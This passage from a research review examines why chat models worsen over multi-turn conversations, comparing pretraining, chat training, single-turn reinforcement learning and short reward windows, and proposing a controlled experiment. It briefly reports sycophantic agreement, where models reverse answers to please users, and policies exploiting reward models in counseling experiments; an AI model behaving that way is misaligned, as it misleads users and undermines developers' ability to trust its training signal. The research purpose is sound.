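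The last column is the most useful for telling the accounts apart, because a general weakness would appear in the same turns even if developers changed which turns they scored. Without that change, a model that gets worse as a conversation goes on may look as if it behaves well only in the early, scored turns.

### Did the weakness come from pretraining?

The models in these experiments were finished chat models, which their developers had already trained on example conversations and usually also with human preferences or other rewards. A weakness in such a model could come from any of these stages.

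One comparison hints that chat training contributes to these failures. When Li and colleagues replaced the replies with "Acknowledged," the models received much the same text as in Laban and colleagues' bulleted list, but divided into turns. They scored 0.58 on average, compared with about 0.74 for complete instructions, while the list lowered performance by only 5% in the models Laban and colleagues tested. Trouble with long text can't explain much of that difference. Models learn what a turn is mainly from chat training, which may also teach them to answer the last message at the expense of the others. The evidence is indirect, because the two studies used different models and the bulleted list came with an instruction to take every point into account.

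A more direct test is to compare checkpoints of one model from different stages of training, as *TurnWise* did for Olmo 3 7B, an open model. After supervised training, its win rate was 23.9% on single-turn prompts and 10.0% in multi-turn conversations. After DPO, the figures were 42.8% and 37.4%. Preference training therefore narrowed the gap in this model from 13.9 points to 5.4, even though all the preference data was single-turn. These tests don't measure self-conditioning, because a strong model wrote the earlier replies.

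*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found the opposite when it scored models on 80 two-turn conversations. Llama-3.1-Instruct scored 1.04 points lower on the second turn than on the first. The drop grew to 1.45 after more supervised training, to 1.48 with DPO, and to as much as 1.78 with variants of DPO. Supervised training alone produced almost the same drop as standard DPO, so the paper's suggestion that DPO teaches a model to commit to its first answer could apply only to the variants. Together, the two comparisons suggest that the effect depends on the training data as well as the method.

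For reversed answers, the evidence points more clearly to training after pretraining. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), the source of SYCON Bench, used example dialogues to get pretrained models to hold a debate. Llama-3.1-8B kept its initial position at the second turn 94% of the time, and Gemma-2-9B 92%. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) gave pretrained and finished versions of the same models identical prompts containing misleading cues. The pretrained versions almost never followed the cues. They may have responded less because they hadn't been trained on that style of prompt, but their internal representations also showed only a weak trace of the bias, which later training made three to five times stronger.

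*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found something similar in Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the attention heads (parts of the network that move information between tokens) involved in agreeing with a user's opinion were already active in the pretrained model. Among those in the earlier layers, the ten strongest had more than twice the effect after instruction tuning. Pretraining apparently creates the mechanism, and later training strengthens it.

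Older comparisons looked at consistency across separate questions, not within a conversation, and their results are mixed. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) found that pretrained models were generally more consistent than their chat versions. *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?* (Fierro, Li and Søgaard, 2024) found that instruction tuning made LLaMA models more consistent, mainly on factual questions.

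None of these studies tests one model on the same long conversations after pretraining, supervised training and reinforcement learning. Sinha and colleagues' running-total task would suit such a test because its answers are short and a pretrained model can follow it from a few examples. Researchers could give each checkpoint the same histories, some correct and some full of errors. If the pretrained model already self-conditioned as strongly as the later checkpoints, the reward would be an unlikely cause. If the effect grew only during reinforcement learning, researchers could then repeat that stage with a reward model that reads the whole conversation.

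## Could single-turn training explain the same failures?

Single-turn training can explain why policies answer too early and repeat wrong answers, and it probably contributes to dropped constraints. It explains contradictions poorly, because the policies in these experiments changed their answers too rarely.

In single-turn training, the episode ends after one reply, so training never favors a good second reply over a bad one. This would be true even if the reward model read its whole input and judged it perfectly.

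Some training prompts do contain earlier turns. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) describes the usual method, which turns everything in a dataset conversation up to the user's last message into one long prompt and trains the policy only on the reply. The policy then practices later turns, but it didn't write the earlier replies. Suppose it makes a bad early guess in 40% of its own conversations, but only 2% of the training prompts contain one. The policy then gets little practice at withdrawing bad guesses, though it will often need to do so. This mismatch between training and use is called *covariate shift*.

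Single-turn training can still improve later turns, because the same weights produce every reply. In Olmo 3, for example, single-turn preference data narrowed the gap between single-turn and multi-turn quality. The single-turn explanation therefore predicts only that later turns will lag behind.

### Giving the same wrong answer five times

Math problems are a good test because a program can check each answer and the reward has no missing context. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B to solve math problems in one turn, then gave it five turns per problem, asking it to try again after each wrong answer. In about 70% of the cases where the policy failed all five times, it gave the same wrong answer every time.

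That share probably overstates how often the policy gets stuck, because a policy that repeats one wrong answer always fails, while one that varies its answers sometimes finds the right one and is then not counted.

The researchers also compared published models before and after single-turn reinforcement learning, using the share of answers that differed from all the model's earlier ones:

| Algorithm | Model size | Distinct answers before | After |
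|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 32 billion parameters | 78.0% | 65.7% |
| Dr. GRPO | 1.5 billion | 38.0% | 15.4% |
| GRPO | 0.5 billion | 34.0% | 24.3% |
| PPO | 7 billion | 57.6% | 51.7% |

All four "before" models had only been pretrained, so some of their variety may have been noise. A model that guesses at random gives many distinct answers without using the feedback.

The paper explains the repetition through *entropy*, which measures how widely a policy spreads its probability q(y) over the possible answers:

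H(q) = −Σ q(y) ln q(y)

Reinforcement learning tends to lower entropy by concentrating probability on a few answers. The chance that two independent answers to the same question match is the *collision probability*:

Coll(q) = Σ q(y)² ≥ exp(−H(q))

The sum is the average value of q(y) when answers are drawn from q. Because the logarithm is concave, the log of this average is at least the average of ln q(y), which equals −H(q). Lower entropy therefore raises the minimum chance of a repeat.

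Suppose a policy initially gives each of five answers 20% of the time. Two answers match 20% of the time, and all five turns agree in 0.16% of conversations. If training moves 90% of the probability to one answer and leaves 2.5% on each of the others, entropy falls from 1.61 to 0.46. Two answers then match 81% of the time, above the lower bound of 63%, and all five turns agree 59% of the time. For all five to agree 70% of the time, one answer would need about 93% of the probability.

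The proof assumes that the policy answers afresh each turn, ignoring the conversation, so it can't explain why the policy ignores feedback. A policy could give an answer 93% probability at first and still switch after feedback that it was wrong. It may fail to switch because it has had too little practice with such feedback, or because of self-conditioning, the tendency to copy patterns from earlier replies. In a printed example, the trained policy repeats its reasoning almost word for word from turn to turn, which looks more like copying than like five fresh attempts.

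On the same problem, a puzzle about numbers assigned to letters, the model guessed 2, 0, −1, 1 and −1 before this training, while the trained policy answered 2 every time. The paper counts both conversations as failures, but the original model's fourth guess, 1, was correct. The checker probably rejected it because the model wrote "X = 1" instead of the number alone. Some of the improvement from reinforcement learning may therefore come from learning the answer format.

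Despite the repetition, single-turn training raised the model's success rate over five turns on the math problems from 52.3% to 79.7%. The model got worse at revising its answers, but it presumably made up for this by solving many more problems on the first attempt.

The researchers then trained policies over several turns, with a request to try again after each wrong answer. A correct answer earned less the later it came, and repetition carried a penalty:

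penalty = λ · (1 − distinct answers / turns)

The penalty is 0.8λ for five identical answers and zero for five different ones. During training, the share of distinct answers rose from 80% to over 90%.

The main reported gain from multi-turn training, up to 14%, comes from a comparison with a single-turn policy that wrote five independent answers. Across five models, five-turn success on the math problems rose by 5.5 to 10.9 percentage points. For the 3-billion-parameter model, it rose from 79.7% to 88.5%. Allowing ten turns in training worked no better than allowing five.

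The repetition penalty makes it harder to credit the extra turns alone. It compares answers across the whole conversation, so the version with the penalty changes both what the reward is based on and how many turns the policy trains on.

### Answering too early, yet more accurately

In *ICPO*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) argue that training with an answer check makes models worse at conversation by making them overconfident. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on complete math problems and tested them on problems that a simulated user revealed in pieces. After training, the models attempted an answer more often while information was still missing, and asked for clarification less often. Accuracy was higher in conversations where the first attempt came later, as Laban and colleagues had also found.

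But final accuracy in these conversations rose. The table compares ordinary answer-check training with the researchers' own method, called ICPO:

| Model | Before | Answer check | ICPO | ICPO's gain over "before" | ICPO's gain over answer check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 17.0% | 26.1% | 32.8% | 93% | 26% |
| 7 billion parameters | 35.4% | 47.2% | 55.4% | 56% | 17% |

The average gain over answer-check training is about 22%, not the 75% stated in the paper. The 75% figure matches the average gain over the models before training.

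Answer-check training therefore encouraged a bad conversational habit while improving multi-turn accuracy. Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to better math, which is plausible. Accuracy might have risen further without the habit. The paper doesn't report accuracy on the same problems given whole, so we can't tell whether the gap between single-turn and multi-turn performance grew. On six sets of harder problems given whole, average accuracy rose by about 36% in relative terms for both models. Multi-turn accuracy rose by 54% for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one, so there is no clear sign that multi-turn performance fell behind.

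ICPO is also single-turn training. Another language model removes one or two conditions from some problems, which makes them unsolvable. The policy writes one reply to each problem. On an incomplete problem, it gets a reward of 1 for asking, discussing, hedging or declining, and 0 for attempting an answer. On a complete problem, it gets 1 only for a correct answer, so a policy that always declines misses the reward on those problems.

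Standard math training contains only solvable problems, so the policy is never rewarded for waiting for more information. Adding incomplete problems and rewarding suitable replies to them partly corrected early guessing in conversation, even though training still had only one turn and the policy never saw what happened after it asked a question. This counts against the idea that the length of training episodes alone causes early guessing.

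Low entropy explains less of the problem. Four methods designed to stop the policy from collapsing onto a few answers raised the larger model's accuracy from 47.2% to between 47.7% and 51.6%, while ICPO reached 55.4%. More varied answers help somewhat, but the policy also has to learn when to withhold an answer.

### Practice on later turns, without a new reward model

Learning to wait doesn't help once the policy has made a mistake. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, trained policies to recover from conversations that had already gone wrong. They first used GPT-4o to find the source of wrong final answers, and it traced more than 70–90% of them to earlier replies, depending on the model. They had selected problems that each model usually solved when given all the information at once. That selection removes many cases in which the final reply would have failed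 by itself, so the share of errors that come from earlier replies is probably lower in general.

For training, they split grade-school math problems into pieces, collected conversations about them, and kept those where the policy did worse than it would have with the whole problem in one message. They also included conversations where the user corrected wrong information. The policy trained only on the final reply, with everything before it fixed.

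The simplest version used GRPO and an answer check. The paper's version added a second reward, the geometric mean of the probabilities the original model would assign to the reply's tokens if given the whole problem at once. This favors replies that resemble what the model would have written without the misleading history.

| Qwen2.5 model and task | Before | Answer check | With the second reward |
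|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, math in pieces | 49.3% | 63.6% | 71.5% |
| 7 billion, math in pieces | 63.8% | 80.3% | 85.7% |
| 7 billion, math with corrections | 66.9% | 83.6% | 82.2% |
| 7 billion, code in pieces | 31.2% | 33.6% | 35.0% |

For the larger model, the answer check alone produced most of the gain on math. The check was crude and, during training, accepted any reply with the correct number among its last four numbers. It read none of the conversation, but it wasn't context-limited, because the correct number depended on every condition the user had stated. A reward can therefore depend on early turns without reading them, if someone has already worked out the correct answer from those turns.

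Without an answer check, the second reward still did about as well as the full method. In that version, the original model judged replies with all of the user's conditions in its input, so this reward also depended on the early turns.

*Found in Conversation* describes a fix that uses no reward. The researchers first trained each model on example conversations in which the assistant waits or asks while information is missing. They then used the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher received the whole problem as a bulleted list, while the student received it over several turns, with its own earlier replies in between. Training brought the student's token probabilities on the final answer closer to the teacher's.

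Across five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, this brought accuracy on split problems to 92–100% of what the original models achieved with the list. The smallest model reached 100%, but its accuracy with the list fell by 7.6 points. For Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers tested the steps separately:

| Training | Accuracy on split problems |
|---|---|
| None | 44.7% |
| Example conversations | 55.6% |
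| Plus self-teaching, with earlier replies from a fixed set | 60.0% |
| Plus self-teaching, with the model's own earlier replies | 71.7% |

The last two rows are the most direct evidence for the single-turn account. They share the same teacher and training objective, and the 11.7-point difference comes from whether the model practiced after its own replies or after prepared ones. The prepared replies all declined to answer, so they may also have been less varied than the model's own.

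Training on ordinary conversations also helps. In *TurnWise*, adding 10,000 synthetic multi-turn conversations to Olmo 3's supervised training cut the gap between single-turn and multi-turn win rates from 13.9 points to 1.0, almost entirely by improving the multi-turn replies. It also lowered scores on tests of knowledge and instruction following. Adding up to 20,000 conversations to the preference data narrowed a smaller gap, from 5.4 points to 1.3, without a consistent loss on those tests. However, every request in the benchmark makes sense without the earlier turns, so these gains don't show that the model got better at following constraints set early in a conversation.

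The clearest comparison of single-turn and multi-turn training comes from circuit design. *SLIC* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to adjust amplifier circuits using simulator results. With the same reward design, one policy trained on single adjustments and another on runs of up to eight. Both then had eight turns to meet four targets. The single-turn policy succeeded on 61.6% of tasks and the eight-turn policy on 87.1%. On circuit layouts absent from training, the rates were 47.6% and 70.6%.

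Even the single-turn policy far outperformed the model both policies started from, which met the targets on 26.5% of the familiar tasks. Practice on one step transferred to later steps, though not fully. The number of turns wasn't the only difference between the two policies, because the eight-turn method also chose which of several sampled adjustments to continue from. And a simulator reports the circuit's current state at every step, whereas a user may state a constraint early and never mention it again.

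### What a successful repair says about the cause

These repairs are evidence against a fixed limit in the underlying model, at least for math problems that fit easily in its context. Chen and colleagues found that splitting problems into pieces lowered the chance of a correct answer by over 20% on average with one attempt, but by less than 7% when only one of eight attempts had to be correct. The models could often still reach the right answer, but were less likely to do so on any given attempt.

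The repairs show that developers can fix much of the problem without training a new reward model, but they don't establish whether the reward caused it. Even if a short-window reward had taught a policy to neglect early turns, new examples of good conversations could correct that habit.

The signals used in the repairs were also unusually good, because the answer checks, the second reward and the self-teaching all reflected the complete problem. None of the experiments trained a policy on its own later turns with a reward model that didn't read the early ones. Such training might help little, since the policy would still get no credit for respecting a first message that the reward model hadn't read.

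The math results also don't cover all four behaviors. For example, they don't show whether a model will keep avoiding a donor's name for twelve turns, because each problem requires only one final answer.

### Where single-turn training looks like a short-sighted reward

For the first reply, single-turn training is equivalent to a next-turn reward, because both credit the reply only for its own score. If writing the wedding speech immediately scores higher than asking whose wedding it is, both favor writing the speech. So we can't tell from an early guess which kind of training the policy had.

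Single-turn training and a next-turn reward should produce different behavior at the second turn. If a policy trains on whole conversations with a next-turn reward, its second reply is scored separately, so it can learn to recover from a bad opening. A policy trained only on opening messages gets no practice at this. If a policy guesses early, good recovery would point to the next-turn reward as the cause, while poor recovery would point to single-turn training. *SLIC* fits this distinction, because its eight-turn policy improved even though training judged each adjustment by its own result, without looking further ahead.

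The models that Laban and colleagues tested guessed early and recovered poorly. That fits single-turn training, but self-conditioning predicts it too.

A short reward window is a separate problem, and it can matter in single-turn training only when the prompts contain earlier turns.

### Crossing the training horizon with the reward window

Existing comparisons often change several things at once. *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (2026) compares sales agents trained with and without multi-turn conversations. The agent trained without them had a lower conversion rate (21.6% versus 24.4%) and a lower compliance score. But it was also trained with a different reward, a weighted sum of scores for single turns, so either change could explain the difference.

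A better design would vary both the length of training episodes and how much of the conversation the reward model read. The counseling experiments in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* varied only episode length, and policies exploited the reward model at both lengths. The two runs also differed in how they assigned credit.

A full experiment would train four policies from the same starting model:

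- **A**: the policy writes one reply to an existing history, and the reward model reads everything.
- **B**: the policy writes one reply to an existing history, and the reward model reads the last four turns.
- **C**: the policy writes every reply in a conversation, and the reward model reads everything.
- **D**: the policy writes every reply in a conversation, and the reward model reads the last four turns.

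The policy should always receive the full conversation, which would state a constraint in the first message and later make breaking it attractive. In A and B, the developer would cut existing conversations at different turns so that all four policies trained equally often at each turn. The reward for each reply would be that reply's score alone, and all four runs would use the same number of scored replies and the same KL penalty. A later experiment could include the scores of future turns in the reward.

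If one cause dominated, the share of replies that break the constraint would follow a simple pattern:

| Main cause | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reward window | Low | High | Low | High |
| Single-turn training | High | High | Low | Low |
| Limits of the underlying model | High | High | High | High |

The causes could also combine. Writing A, B, C and D for the four violation rates, the average effects are:

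window effect = ½ · [(B − A) + (D − C)]

single-turn effect = ½ · [(A − C) + (B − D)]

interaction = (D − C) − (B − A)

Suppose training on whole conversations instead of single turns lowers the violation rate from 20% to 10% when the reward model reads everything, but raises it from 30% to 40% when it doesn't. The window effect is 20 points, and the single-turn effect is zero because the two changes cancel out. The interaction is also 20 points, so single-turn training still matters. The increase from 30% to 40% could happen if a policy broke the constraint early, received no penalty, and then copied its own violation in later turns. An experiment with only two of the four policies would not reveal the interaction.

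The developer should train each policy several times, because two runs with identical settings can produce policies that behave differently. The developer should then test every policy on histories that follow the constraint and on histories that the policy generated itself. If lack of practice is the problem, A and B should do worst after their own mistakes. If B and D have learned to neglect only what lies outside the window, they should comply about as often as A and C when the user's latest message repeats the constraint.
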